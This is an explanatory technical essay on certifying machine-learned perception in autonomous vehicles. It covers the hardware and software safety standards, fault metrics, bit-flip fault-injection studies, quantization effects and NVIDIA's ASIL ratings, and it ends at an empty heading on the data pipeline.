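# Certifying learned models in autonomous vehicles: the compute, the data pipeline and the model

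## What has to be certified, and why split it into three layers?

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, and current designs do much of this with learned models. A learned model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose coefficients, the weights, come from training on examples, so no programmer writes the rule that separates a pedestrian from a lamp post. Many ordinary cars use the same technology in driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. Before any of these vehicles goes on the road, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. The car industry has long relied on certification for part of that work. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or process meets stated requirements.

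An assessor can divide the certification of a vehicle that drives by a learned model into three layers. The compute layer is the chip, operating system, drivers, compiler and inference software that run the trained model in the vehicle. The data pipeline is the people, tools and procedures that collect, label, select, store and version the data for training and testing. The model layer is the trained network, which an assessor judges by its outputs on given inputs. A common view is that compute is the easiest layer to certify and the model the hardest.

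### One image, from camera to brake

A car has a forward camera and a pedestrian detector that can trigger emergency braking. At dusk, a child steps off the kerb between two parked cars. The camera records a full HD frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels with three colour values each, a little over six million numbers. Pre-processing evens out the light, removes sensor noise and scales the image to the size the network accepts. The detector then, at least conceptually, places a box around each object and gives each box a class, here "car", "car" and "pedestrian". A tracking component adds the child to a list of nearby objects and estimates where she is heading. Decision software compares her path with the car's and sends a command to the brakes if the two meet too soon. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain for a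 detector of road signs, and the same chain works for pedestrians.

Now suppose the car does not brake. One possible cause is a flipped bit. A stray particle or a disturbance in the supply voltage turns a stored 0 into a 1, which changes one weight so much that the model no longer draws a box around the child. When an engineer replays the same frame on a healthy chip, the model detects the child.

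The chip may also be working correctly while the fault lies in the training labels. Months earlier, the people who labelled the images may have left small children without boxes or given them the wrong class. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels among the things that damage a detector. Replaying the frame on another chip would not fix this error. The test results may not reveal it either, because if the same people labelled the test images and made the same mistakes, the score counts a missed child as a correct answer.

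The network can also miss the child when the chip and labels are both sound. The training set may have held few children at dusk between parked cars, and training tends to favor low average error over accuracy on rare cases. Or the network may rely on a cue that happened to accompany pedestrians in the training pictures. The National Academies' report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to depend on snow in the background; a pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on zebra crossings. Some frames are also ambiguous, such as those showing a distant figure in poor light. The report concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers have to plan around its errors.

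The data pipeline and the model overlap. If the network misses the child because the training set contained hardly anyone like her, whoever planned the data collection shares the fault. Still, the three failures call for different investigations. A hardware engineer can find the flipped bit without knowing what the network is meant to detect, and an auditor can find the bad labels without running the network. If the chip works and the labels are correct, only tests on images can reveal that the network misses the child.

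### Certificates, approvals and safety cases

A process certificate confirms that a company works in a prescribed way, while a product certificate confirms that a specific version of an item meets the requirements. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified both a process and a product for the chipmaker NVIDIA, namely its automotive product lifecycle and its vehicle operating system DriveOS 6.0 (NVIDIA, 2025). The difference matters for the pedestrian detector because a company could hold a certificate for an excellent labelling procedure and still ship a detector that misses children.

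Neither kind of certificate gives a manufacturer permission to sell a car. In the European Union, a government authority must approve each vehicle type before sale, a process called type approval. In *AI certification*, a trade-press survey, Flaherty names Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144 as the basis for type approval and notes that, when he wrote, they did not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The EU's AI Act does not directly fill this gap, because systems under type approval remain mainly subject to the vehicle rules. The United States requires no approval before sale. Manufacturers there self-certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test vehicles and order recalls afterwards. In both systems, a private assessor's certificate serves as evidence.

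Another way to present the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paterson and colleagues describe splitting a top claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one. For the detector, the top claim might be that the car brakes in time for pedestrians on city streets at up to 50 km/h. The supporting claims would be that the chip executes the network faithfully, that the training and test data represent those streets, and that the network misses pedestrians no more often than a stated limit. Every claim depends on assumptions about where and how the car operates, and the argument is valid only as long as those assumptions hold.

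How strict all this has to be depends on the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Engineers set the level by judging how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well a driver or anyone else could still prevent the harm. Failing to detect a child is therefore a greater risk in a driverless taxi than in a car whose driver is watching the road. According to O'Brien's (2025) slides from the certification company exida, *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a higher level requires more stringent design and validation and lowers the permitted probability of hardware failure.

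### What the three standards cover

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. It covers random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit, and systematic faults, which are design or coding mistakes present in every copy of the product. According to NVIDIA's *Safe Travels*, the standard requires software to detect failures during operation and developers to guard against systematic faults throughout the V-model. The V-model is the industry's usual diagram of development. One arm runs down from safety requirements to design and code, and the other runs up through tests that check each level of the design against its specification.

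A car with no faults in this sense can still run over a child. ISO 21448, better known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise because a function performs too poorly for the situation. Simkin (2021) gives two sources of these hazards: an insufficient specification of what the vehicle should do, and an insufficient specification or performance of the electronic elements that do it. For example, a detector might miss a child lying on a sledge because nobody required it to recognise a child in that position, which is a gap in the specification, or because the network fails to meet that requirement, which is a performance problem.

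The mislabelled children do not fit neatly under either standard. The labelling was a human mistake during development, which resembles a systematic fault, but it produced a network that performs badly and has no line of code to correct. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, is meant for AI elements in road vehicles and covers all of these causes. (PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document with less standing than a full international standard.) According to its introduction, it tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but needs no awareness of the traffic around it. Analysis of vehicle-level hazards remains under the older standards.

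ISO/PAS 8800 does not set pass marks. Its drafters judged that AI applications vary too widely, and change too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO also notes that it covers machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. O'Brien sees an advantage in this approach, because companies can develop their own techniques, and a drawback, because the industry has not agreed on how to demonstrate that AI risk is acceptably low. Two months after ISO/PAS 8800 was published, the announcement of exida's *Bridging the Gap between AI Standards and Safe AI* (2025) still described the handling of machine-learning risk in design and validation as an open problem.

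### Why code review does not reach the weights

Conventional braking software starts from written requirements. An engineer assigns each requirement to a part of the design, a programmer writes code for it, and an assessor can follow the trail in both directions: every requirement has code, and all the code answers to some requirement. O'Brien shows nine checks that assessors build on this trail and lists seven of them as not directly applicable to a typical AI model:

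- tracing requirements to the implementation
- code coverage analysis
- static code analysis
- statement and branch testing
- unit testing
- module testing
- testing at internal interfaces

Branch testing is meant to ensure that every line of code has run at least once before the product ships, so that no untested line behaves unexpectedly. But a typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of an empty car park gives full coverage without showing whether the network can detect children. Unit testing fails for a different reason. It needs a component with its own function, and nobody can say what an individual weight in a layer should be. ISO/PAS 8800 evidently takes both problems into account, since it has one annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and another on how to identify software units inside a neural network.

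O'Brien's list of lost checks omits two: code review and black-box testing. A reviewer can usefully read the script that trained the network, but the network's behaviour is encoded in its weights. That leaves black-box testing, which means feeding in images and examining the outputs.

The National Academies' report traces the difficulty to the specification. In a learned component, training examples take the place of a written functional specification. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the network behaves sensibly between the examples. Researchers can prove that some networks resist small changes to the pixels, but the methods cover only narrow kinds of change and do not scale to large networks. The report concludes that verification has to rely on testing.

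People in the industry disagree about how far existing certification practice applies to learned models. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Uncertainty of Certifying AI for Automotive*, which predates ISO/PAS 8800, David Fritz of Siemens EDA argues that trained weights are like any other software that runs on hardware and can be certified to ISO 26262 in the same way, by injecting faults into the chip, feeding in false data and observing the results. Riccardo Vincelli of the chipmaker Renesas agrees about the hardware, where he sees no need for change, but he doubts that learned software can always comply, because ISO 26262 was made for deterministic programs and AI is probabilistic.

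Fritz's argument works for the compute layer. Fault injection can show how the system handles a flipped bit, but it cannot show that the system will detect a child at dusk when the chip is working correctly. Vincelli's word "probabilistic" needs qualifying. The weights don't change after training, so the same input always gives the same output, as Flaherty points out. The uncertainty is about which images the vehicle will encounter on the road.

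### Where the three layers come from

The case for the ranking rests on how far an assessor can specify each layer in advance, inspect it, and test it to completion.

Compute does well on all three counts. Engineers know what the product of two numbers should be, so they can write down the requirement, examine the circuit and compare its output with a reference. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a test can try them all. A whole chip is too complicated to test exhaustively, but it is made of parts with known functions, and engineers have decades of data on how such parts fail. The hardware metrics of ISO 26262 use this kind of data.

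The data pipeline is harder to certify because nobody can write a complete list of the scenes the data should contain. An auditor can still check the labelling by reading the company's rules, watching the annotators work and re-labelling a sample of images.

All three kinds of evidence are insufficient for the model. There is no definition of a child in terms of pixel values. An inspector can print out the weights but cannot tell from them how the model will behave. If each of the six million numbers in a frame can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. Almost all of those frames are noise, but no one knows how to list the rest.

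This reasoning is plausible, but it is hard to say who first drew the conclusion, and no single document appears to state the ranking. Work from exida comes closest and supports parts of it. In her slides, O'Brien reports a consensus that assessors analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. She draws the AI model as a separate object, with requirements that drive data collection and data that optimise the model. She says that both AI model behaviour and data representing complex environments need new design and verification techniques. She therefore places both data and model beyond established practice, as the ranking does, but puts neither above the other.

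According to its announcement, exida's *Artificial Intelligence, Standards, and Certifications for Automotive Applications* (2025) explains which standards and certification routes apply to vehicle integrators, neural network developers and toolchain suppliers. Dividing the field by customer makes sense for a company that sells assessments, but it doesn't match the three layers. For example, a toolchain supplier may sell a compiler that prepares a network for the vehicle's chip, which belongs to the compute layer, or a framework for training networks in a data centre, which does not. The list also omits data suppliers, although labelling is often a separate business.

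exida's own services tell something about the difference between compute and model. The company already certifies conventional hardware and software. For learned components, exida (2023) outlined an assessment scheme with two parts, one that checks the design process against strict requirements and one that analyses the model's performance statistically. In exida's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Services* the company describes a strategy still in development, for "some ML models in some applications", and states that the scheme is not yet part of its accreditation, the outside confirmation that a certifier is competent for a given kind of work. One company's list of services is thin evidence about a whole industry. It does point the way the ranking would predict.

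Other authors divide the subject differently. Flaherty, writing mainly about aviation, separates the data, the learning process and the model, and argues that engineers can verify and certify all three. NVIDIA divides its safety programme into platform, algorithmic and ecosystem safety, without ranking them, and puts both data tools and driving software under algorithmic safety.

One of O'Brien's methods shows why an assessor cannot judge the model layer alone. Network Generalization Prediction estimates how often a network will fail in a new place from how often it failed in each kind of situation during testing:

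λ_O = Σ λ(x) · p_O(x)

Here x is a context, such as a dry street by day; λ(x) is the failure rate that testers measured in that context; p_O(x) is how often the context occurs in operating domain O; and the sum runs over all contexts in the domain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 500 by night. In a city where 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002, or 2.9 misses per 10,000. In a city where 40% happen at night, the rate is 8.6 per 10,000, nearly three times as high, even though the chip, the training data and the weights are the same. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the list of contexts, and people in the data pipeline decide whether "child between parked cars" is on it.

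### Two other ways to divide the work

Paterson and colleagues propose a six-stage process called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each stage contributes a piece of the safety case.

1. *Scoping* fixes the system, the surroundings and the hazards for which the claims about the learned component will hold.
2. *Requirements* turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the component. "Brake in time for pedestrians" becomes something like a minimum detection rate at a given distance.
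3. *Data management* sets requirements for the data that developers use to train, validate and test the network.
4. *Model learning* covers the training itself.
5. *Verification* checks the candidate network on inputs that were absent from training.
6. *Deployment* asks whether the component still meets the vehicle's safety requirements once it runs inside the vehicle.

The process is iterative. If verification shows that the detector fails in heavy rain, the team may have to tighten the robustness requirements, then collect more rainy images and train again.

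ISO/PAS 8800 covers similar topics, organized into clauses. Two of them, on safety management and on the assurance argument, apply throughout. The others correspond approximately to AMLAS and the three layers, as shown below, because neither scheme was written with these layers in mind.

| Part of the work | AMLAS stage | ISO/PAS 8800 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Compute layer | Deployment, in part | None of its own; ISO 26262 applies |
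| Data pipeline | Data management | 11, data |
| Model layer | Verification | 12, verification and validation; 13, safety analysis |
| *Outside the three layers:* | | |
| Deciding what is safe enough | Scoping; requirements | 9, AI safety requirements |
| The training run | Model learning | 10, technologies and development measures; 15, frameworks and tools |
| The vehicle in use | Deployment | 14, measures during operation |

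The three-layer split is weakest in the lower half of the table. Someone has to decide how many missed pedestrians are tolerable before anyone can test against that limit, and that decision belongs to no layer. The training run doesn't clearly belong to any layer either. A bug in the training software could spoil the detector even if the data and the vehicle's chip are sound, and an assessor who looked only at the three layers would have to catch the damage in the test results. Flaherty's list handles this better because it includes the learning process as a separate item.

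The split is useful because it separates kinds of evidence. Failure rates of circuits, audits of procedures and statistics on test images come from different specialists and support different conclusions. AMLAS, by contrast, follows the order in which a team builds a component, so it contains little about the chip, which usually exists before the project begins.

The ranking of the layers by difficulty is open to doubt, starting with compute, the supposedly easy one. Flaherty reports that graphics processors, the chips that run many modern networks, are hard to certify for aircraft because manufacturers replace the designs every couple of years, treat much of the documentation as a trade secret and often fix errors in driver software without telling anyone. He writes that the current advice in aviation is to use programmable logic chips instead, because developers can trace what runs on them.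 In cars, TÜV SÜD's certificate for DriveOS shows that a supplier can get at least part of the compute layer through an assessment at the strictest automotive level. But the argument that compute is easy to certify holds only if the assessor can see how the chip works, which depends on what the manufacturer is willing to disclose.

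## How is the computer that runs the model certified?

An assessor who certifies the compute layer deals with random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit, separately from systematic faults, such as a coding mistake, because evidence about one is little help with the other. For example, if a mistake in the camera driver occasionally causes the pedestrian detector to receive the previous frame instead of the current one, replacing the chip would not fix it.

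Engineers can estimate how often random faults occur from field returns, ageing tests and particle-beam experiments, but they have no comparable way to count the undiscovered mistakes in a software driver. ISO 26262 therefore sets numerical limits on random faults and addresses systematic faults through rules on how developers specify, review, test and change their work. A chip can have one ASIL for random faults and a different one for systematic faults, as NVIDIA's chips do.

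### Counting hardware failures

Failure rates for electronics usually come in failures per billion hours of operation. ISO 26262 applies three measures to them.

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that cannot directly defeat a safety goal such as "brake for pedestrians". Two kinds of fault count against it: single-point faults, in parts that no safety mechanism covers, and residual faults, which slip past the mechanism that should catch them. With λ as the failure rate of each safety-related part, the formula is

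SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) / Σλ

The latent fault metric (LFM) concerns damage that nobody notices. A circuit that corrects memory errors can break without any effect on the car, until a bit flips and stays flipped. If no self-test finds the broken circuit and the driver has no way to perceive it, the fault is latent. The metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not stay hidden in this way:

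LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

Both results are percentages, so a chip that fails very often could still score well. The third measure is an absolute limit on the average hourly rate at which random hardware failures defeat the safety goal over the vehicle's life.

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
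| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous failures per billion hours | below 100 | below 100 | below 10 |

At ASIL B the standard only recommends these targets. At ASIL D it requires them.

If hardware has 500 failures per billion hours and 99% of them are harmless or detected in time, the remaining 1% comes to 5 dangerous failures per billion hours. That is within the ASIL D limit of 10, and the single-point fault metric is 99%, the minimum ASIL D requires. ASIL D also allows at most 49.5 of the other 495 failures to be latent. The full calculation of the dangerous failure rate adds a usually small term for a latent fault followed by a second fault. If only 90% of failures were harmless or detected in time, 50 dangerous failures per billion hours would remain, which is good enough for ASIL B. A fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day would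 have about 2 dangerous failures a year at 99% and about 18 at 90%.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 99%, which comes from a long table called a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis. In it, engineers list every block of the chip, the ways it can fail, how often it does, and what share of those failures a mechanism catches. Assessors spend much of their time on these shares, because the engineers have to justify each one by argument or experiment. The hourly limit applies to the whole braking function, so if the computer accounts for 5 of the 10 permitted failures, only 5 are left for the camera, the wiring and the brake controller combined.

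### How the computer catches its own faults

The detector's weights stay in memory, often for hours, so memory is the first thing to protect. A common error-correcting code stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Correction can slow memory or reduce its usable capacity, but according to NVIDIA, full memory correction does neither on the IGX T5000, an industrial module built around its Thor chip.

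Processor cores need a different kind of check, since their contents change at every step. In lockstep, two cores run the same instructions and a comparator checks that they agree. A disagreement means that one core is wrong but doesn't identify which, so the usual response is to stop and report the error. NVIDIA lists four such pairs in its Orin chip, all inside a "safety island", a small group of processors that supervises the rest. The detector runs outside the island, on the graphics processor or a dedicated accelerator, and running all its arithmetic twice would roughly double the computation needed.

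In their 2025 study of accelerator faults, discussed below, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues mention a check that takes less computation, which is to use a checksum on each layer's arithmetic. If a layer multiplies a weight matrix W by an input vector x, the sum of all the outputs must equal the column sums of W multiplied by x. The chip can compute the second number with one extra row of multiplications. If the two differ, it repeats the calculation. The match is exact in integer arithmetic, but engineers have to allow for rounding if the layer uses floating-point numbers.

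Self-tests are the main defence against latent faults, which go unnoticed unless the chip is tested for them. They send known patterns through the circuits and compare the results with the expected ones, typically when the car starts or shuts down. In a June 2026 brief on its robotics platform IGX Thor, NVIDIA lists self-tests alongside monitors for temperature, clock and voltage. The brief also describes heartbeats, which are regular signals that one component sends another to show it is still running. A watchdog receives these signals and triggers a safe response if they stop or arrive outside their time window.

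Thor's safety island has its own power rail and clocks. Without them, a voltage dip that corrupted the graphics processor could also disable the island, which supervises it. IGX Thor adds a microcontroller on the circuit board, outside the Thor chip.

A correct answer can also come too late. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. A neural network is easier to time than most software because it does the same arithmetic on every frame, but other programs compete with it for memory, and the step that removes duplicate boxes around one person may take longer in a crowd. Engineers therefore set a time budget for each step and measure or calculate its worst-case time under load. NVIDIA advertises that its vehicle software has a deterministic scheduler, which runs tasks in a predictable order and at predictable times.

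The music player should never be able to delay the brakes or overwrite the detector's weights. ISO 26262's term for this is freedom from interference. NVIDIA's software achieves it with a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating systems that gives each one its own share of memory and processor time. An assessor can test the separation by making the less critical program crash, use too much memory or write to memory it shouldn't, and checking whether this affects the detector.

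### What a flipped bit does to a neural network

Researchers usually find out which bit flips matter by fault injection. They run the network without a fault, run it again with a deliberate bit flip, and compare the outputs. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) did this in a detailed circuit simulation of an accelerator that works with 8-bit numbers. In each run they flipped one randomly chosen bit in the chip's registers, its small working stores, at a random moment. They tested three small image classifiers. A plain three-layer network and LeNet, an early convolutional network, classified handwritten digits, and a version of LeNet classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

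Bit flips matter most in the 32-bit accumulators, where the chip adds up products. A flip there changed the network's chosen class in up to about 25% of cases for the three-layer network, 2.5% for LeNet on digits and 30% for LeNet on photographs. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the class.

For example, suppose an accumulator holds 1,000, and the chip divides by 32 and rounds to get back to 8 bits, which gives 31. If a particle flips the bit worth 8, the sum drops to 992 and the result is still 31. If it flips the bit worth 1,048,576, the result exceeds the 8-bit range and the chip clips it to the maximum, 127. An 8-bit register has no bit that large. The accumulator also holds its running total for longer than most registers hold a value, so a particle has more time to hit it.

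The drop from 25% to 2.5% is the most awkward result for certification, because the accelerator and the images were of the same kind and only the network had changed. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference to LeNet's greater redundancy. Suppose, with an invented rate, that the accumulators suffer 40 undetected flips per billion hours. With the three-layer network, 10 of those flips would change the answer, which is enough to reach the ASIL D limit, compared with 1 for LeNet. The "harmless" share in the hardware metrics thus depends on a model that the chipmaker may never see. A cautious chipmaker can avoid the problem by counting every undetected flip as dangerous, but must then accept a worse score or add protection circuitry.

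The rise to 30% on photographs is harder to interpret. Jonckers and colleagues attribute it to the network's lower accuracy, 70.8% against 98.6%, arguing that a less certain network needs a smaller disturbance to change its answer. That seems right, but the two tests differed in both task and accuracy, so the experiment cannot show which caused the rise. The percentages also come from three tiny classifiers, and they don't carry over to a pedestrian detector, which has millions of weights and has to place boxes as well as choose classes. The mechanism should carry over, because most accelerators compute large sums in wide registers.

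The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format and the value stored. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2.5 into practically zero. *TreeFI* (2026) uses this dependence to choose which flips to test. For each layer and bit position, it groups the values into ranges in which a flip has a similar effect, then samples from those ranges. In tests on two image networks, it needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method. This saves computing time, because each injection requires running the network again and a network with 10 million 32-bit weights has 320 million bits that could be flipped.

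Results also depend on how many bits an experiment flips. TreeFI flips one at a time. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) gives every weight or intermediate result the same small chance of corruption, so one trial can contain many flips. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, a network with a million weights would have about ten corrupted weights per trial. An assessor has to check how many bits each supplier flipped before comparing their error rates. RAPID-DNN also separates faults in weights from faults in intermediate results, which matters because a corrupted intermediate result typically spoils one frame, while a corrupted weight can spoil every frame until the computer repairs or reloads it.

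Random sampling estimates the average effect of a bit flip but can miss rare, very harmful ones. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such flips in the networks of a production driver-assistance system. Their method first finds the weight bits whose corruption changes the driving most, for example by causing unintended acceleration, and then picks the traffic situation in which the change would do the most harm. It found 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the best competing method. This doesn't show that such faults are common, because cosmic rays flip bits at random. But it does show that a low average effect in random injections is weak evidence that no single flip can make the car swerve. Engineers can also use the results to decide where to add protection.

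All these experiments flip bits in software or in simulated circuits, but a real chip can fail in other ways. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) disturbs a commercial accelerator with electromagnetic pulses. It points out that simulated flips in weights cannot reproduce a fault in the program counter, the register that holds the position of the next instruction, or in the records that control where the chip copies data. Such a fault might make the detector skip a layer or read the wrong image. Particle beams can provoke real faults of this kind, but as Jonckers and colleagues note, the experimenter then sees little of what happens inside the chip. A thorough assessment therefore needs both simulated faults and beam tests.

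### The operating system, the compiler and the inference library

Random-fault metrics do not apply to software, because code does not wear out. The operating system is ordinary code with written requirements, so an assessor can use the established checks that do not work on neural weights. These checks also work on the inference library, the code that runs the network in the car, because its operations, such as matrix multiplication, have exactly specified results.

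NVIDIA counts more than 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and over 22,000 safety monitors across its vehicle platform. These self-reported totals indicate the scale of the work better than its quality.

The compiler needs different treatment because it runs on a workstation, not in the car. It turns the trained network into instructions for the vehicle's chip. ISO 26262 classifies it as a tool and assigns it a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, based on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce or hide an error in the product and how likely the developer is to notice. At level 1, the tool needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, the developer has to qualify it, for instance by testing the compiler itself or by showing that its makers developed it to a safety standard.

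Suppose a compiler bug drops one operation from the detector. A team that routinely runs the compiled network on the vehicle's chip and compares its outputs with the original network's would almost certainly notice, and could argue for level 1. The argument is weaker for a bug that appears only on unusual inputs, such as an overflow that occurs when low sun fills the frame, because the comparison reveals that bug only if the test images include low sun.

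A developer can also cite a tool's track record as evidence that it is reliable. NVIDIA describes the development tools behind its vehicle and robotics software as having "proven confidence in use". ISO 26262 accepts this argument, but at ASIL D it recommends testing the tool or developing it to a safety standard more strongly. The argument holds only for the version with the track record, and neural-network compilers change often, so a new release starts with little history.

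### Why the model in the car differs from the model in the laboratory

Developers usually train a network on large data-centre processors with 16- or 32-bit floating-point numbers. To run it in a car, they often convert the weights to 8-bit integers, which take less memory and energy. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so if the weights in a layer range from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.008 apart and a weight of 0.003 rounds to zero.

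The compiler also fuses operations, for example by merging a multiplication, an addition and an activation function into a single step, which skips a rounding in between. It may also add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format has too few digits to keep the 1, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. In some parallel programs the order can vary between runs, so the same weights and image can give different outputs unless the software fixes the order.

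Moving a model to another chip brings more changes. NVIDIA rates Orin at up to 254 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its successor Thor at up to 1,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. A team that ports its detector to Thor therefore has a good reason to try 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. The team would then have a new model to assess, even without retraining.

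Each of these changes shifts the network's scores slightly, even though none of them is a fault, and a slight shift can change the output when a score is near a threshold. If the detector reports a pedestrian only at scores above 0.50, and the child between the parked cars scored 0.52 in the laboratory but scores 0.49 in the car, the detector will not report her.

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), the European aviation regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean distinguish the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on board. They want the developer to measure both models' performance on the test data and explain any difference. The inference model has to keep the trained model's performance, because otherwise the laboratory evidence doesn't apply to the network that flies.

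A developer can test this in several ways. Comparing the two versions layer by layer, on the same images and with an agreed tolerance, is a good way to locate compiler bugs. Comparing the final boxes and scores shows which decisions changed. Running the whole test set on the vehicle's chip gives the performance figure that EASA and Daedalean ask for. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, also includes simulations with the production hardware in the loop, for cases where only the real parts reproduce the correct behaviour.

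Equal performance is a weaker requirement than equal answers. Suppose the laboratory version and the car's version each miss 20 of 10,000 pedestrians, but 8 of the 20 that the car's version misses are different people. The miss rate is unchanged, yet any analysis of which pedestrians the detector misses, and of whether the radar would have caught them, is partly out of date. If the 8 new misses are all children at dusk, there is a new hazard that the average doesn't show. The developer therefore has to compare results on each slice, meaning a subset of images that share a condition, and look at individual changes near the threshold.

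A certificate for the compiler and inference library can show only that they carry out the conversion as specified. Assessing the compute therefore can't settle whether 8 bits are enough for this detector, which requires running the detector on test images.

### What TÜV SÜD assessed on NVIDIA's platform

NVIDIA has published the certification results for its vehicle computers in some detail, which makes them a useful test of the claim that compute is the easy layer to certify. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* (2023) reports that the Orin chip completed TÜV SÜD's concept and product assessments, meeting ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random ones. Orin's circuit board, and the platform that combines the chip and board, had completed only the concept assessment, against ASIL D. Broadly, a concept assessment examines the safety architecture and plans, and a product assessment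 examines the finished item.

Press summaries that call Orin an "ASIL D chip" leave out its ASIL B rating for random faults. ASIL B requires a single-point fault metric of 90%, while ASIL D requires 99%. A manufacturer that wants to use Orin in a function rated ASIL D has to make up the difference elsewhere in the system, for example with a second independent channel that can also brake.

A forum announcement, *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, says that the assessment treated Orin as a "safety element out of context". The chipmaker did not know which car the chip would go into, so it assumed safety requirements and designed to those. The carmaker has to check that the assumptions fit its vehicle. For example, if the safety manual lists an assumed maximum reaction time for a watchdog outside the chip and the car's watchdog is slower, the certificate is still valid but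 doesn't support the carmaker's safety claim for that car.

Less is public about the certification of Thor, the successor. NVIDIA's brief of June 2026, like the NVIDIA edition of February, gives the Thor chip in IGX the same split rating, with a development process up to ASIL D and random-fault integrity of ASIL B. The accompanying documents include a failure modes analysis and an inspection report by TÜV Rheinland, another German inspection company. But IGX is the industrial and robotics product. For the automotive version, DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA claims in *Take It for a Spin* that the product meets ISO 26262 but does not name a level, and its developer site lists support for "up to" ASIL D use cases. A chip rated ASIL B for random faults can support such uses as part of a larger design, so the phrase does not establish the chip's own rating. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public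 certificate for the automotive Thor.

| Product | Systematic faults | Random faults | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier chip (2020) | ASIL D | ASIL C | TÜV SÜD assessment |
| Orin chip (2023) | ASIL D | ASIL B | TÜV SÜD concept and product assessments |
| Thor chip in IGX (2026) | ASIL D, for the process | ASIL B | NVIDIA's statement |
| DRIVE AGX Thor | no level published | no level published | NVIDIA's general claim |

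Xavier, the oldest chip in the table, has the best rating for random faults, which NVIDIA reported when it announced the certificate for DRIVE OS 5.2. Each new generation brought far more computing power, and one plausible reason the rating dropped is that protecting all the added circuitry to the same degree would have taken too much space and energy.

Ratings for the software have risen. TÜV SÜD found DRIVE OS 5.2 suitable for uses up to ASIL B. That certificate included CUDA, NVIDIA's libraries for parallel computing, and TensorRT, its software for optimising and running trained networks. In January 2025, NVIDIA published a statement from a TÜV SÜD executive that DriveOS 6.0 conformed to ASIL D "pending final certification activities". By March 2026, NVIDIA was describing DriveOS as ASIL D-certified. It now says the same of DriveOS's successor, Halos Core, including the support for CUDA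 and TensorRT. A certificate for DriveOS 6.0 does not by itself cover DriveOS 7, which runs on the DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit.

The hypervisor has a different kind of certificate, which covers protection against attackers. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) records a Dutch certificate under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT security, valid from February 2026 to February 2031. The certificate gives no failure rate or ASIL, although an intruder who broke through the hypervisor could endanger the passengers.

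### A computer without faults and a child on the road

Certifying the compute layer can guarantee only that the car computes what the trained network would have computed. This is true even if the chip meets every ASIL D target, the operating system has no bugs, and the compiled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. If the trained network gives the child a score of 0.30, a certified chip will reproduce that score and the car will not brake.

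ISO 21448 covers that hazard, and NVIDIA's safety report illustrates the standard with a missed pedestrian. Topan and colleagues give an illustrative requirement that a driverless car make at most one camera error that matters for a lane change in every 10,000 hours. That is 100,000 errors per billion hours, or 10,000 times the hardware limit at ASIL D. The comparison is rough, since a camera error need not cause a crash and other sensors may compensate for it. But if the numbers are roughly realistic, a detector on certified hardware will miss things far more often because of what it learned than because of a flipped bit.

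## How is the data pipeline certified?

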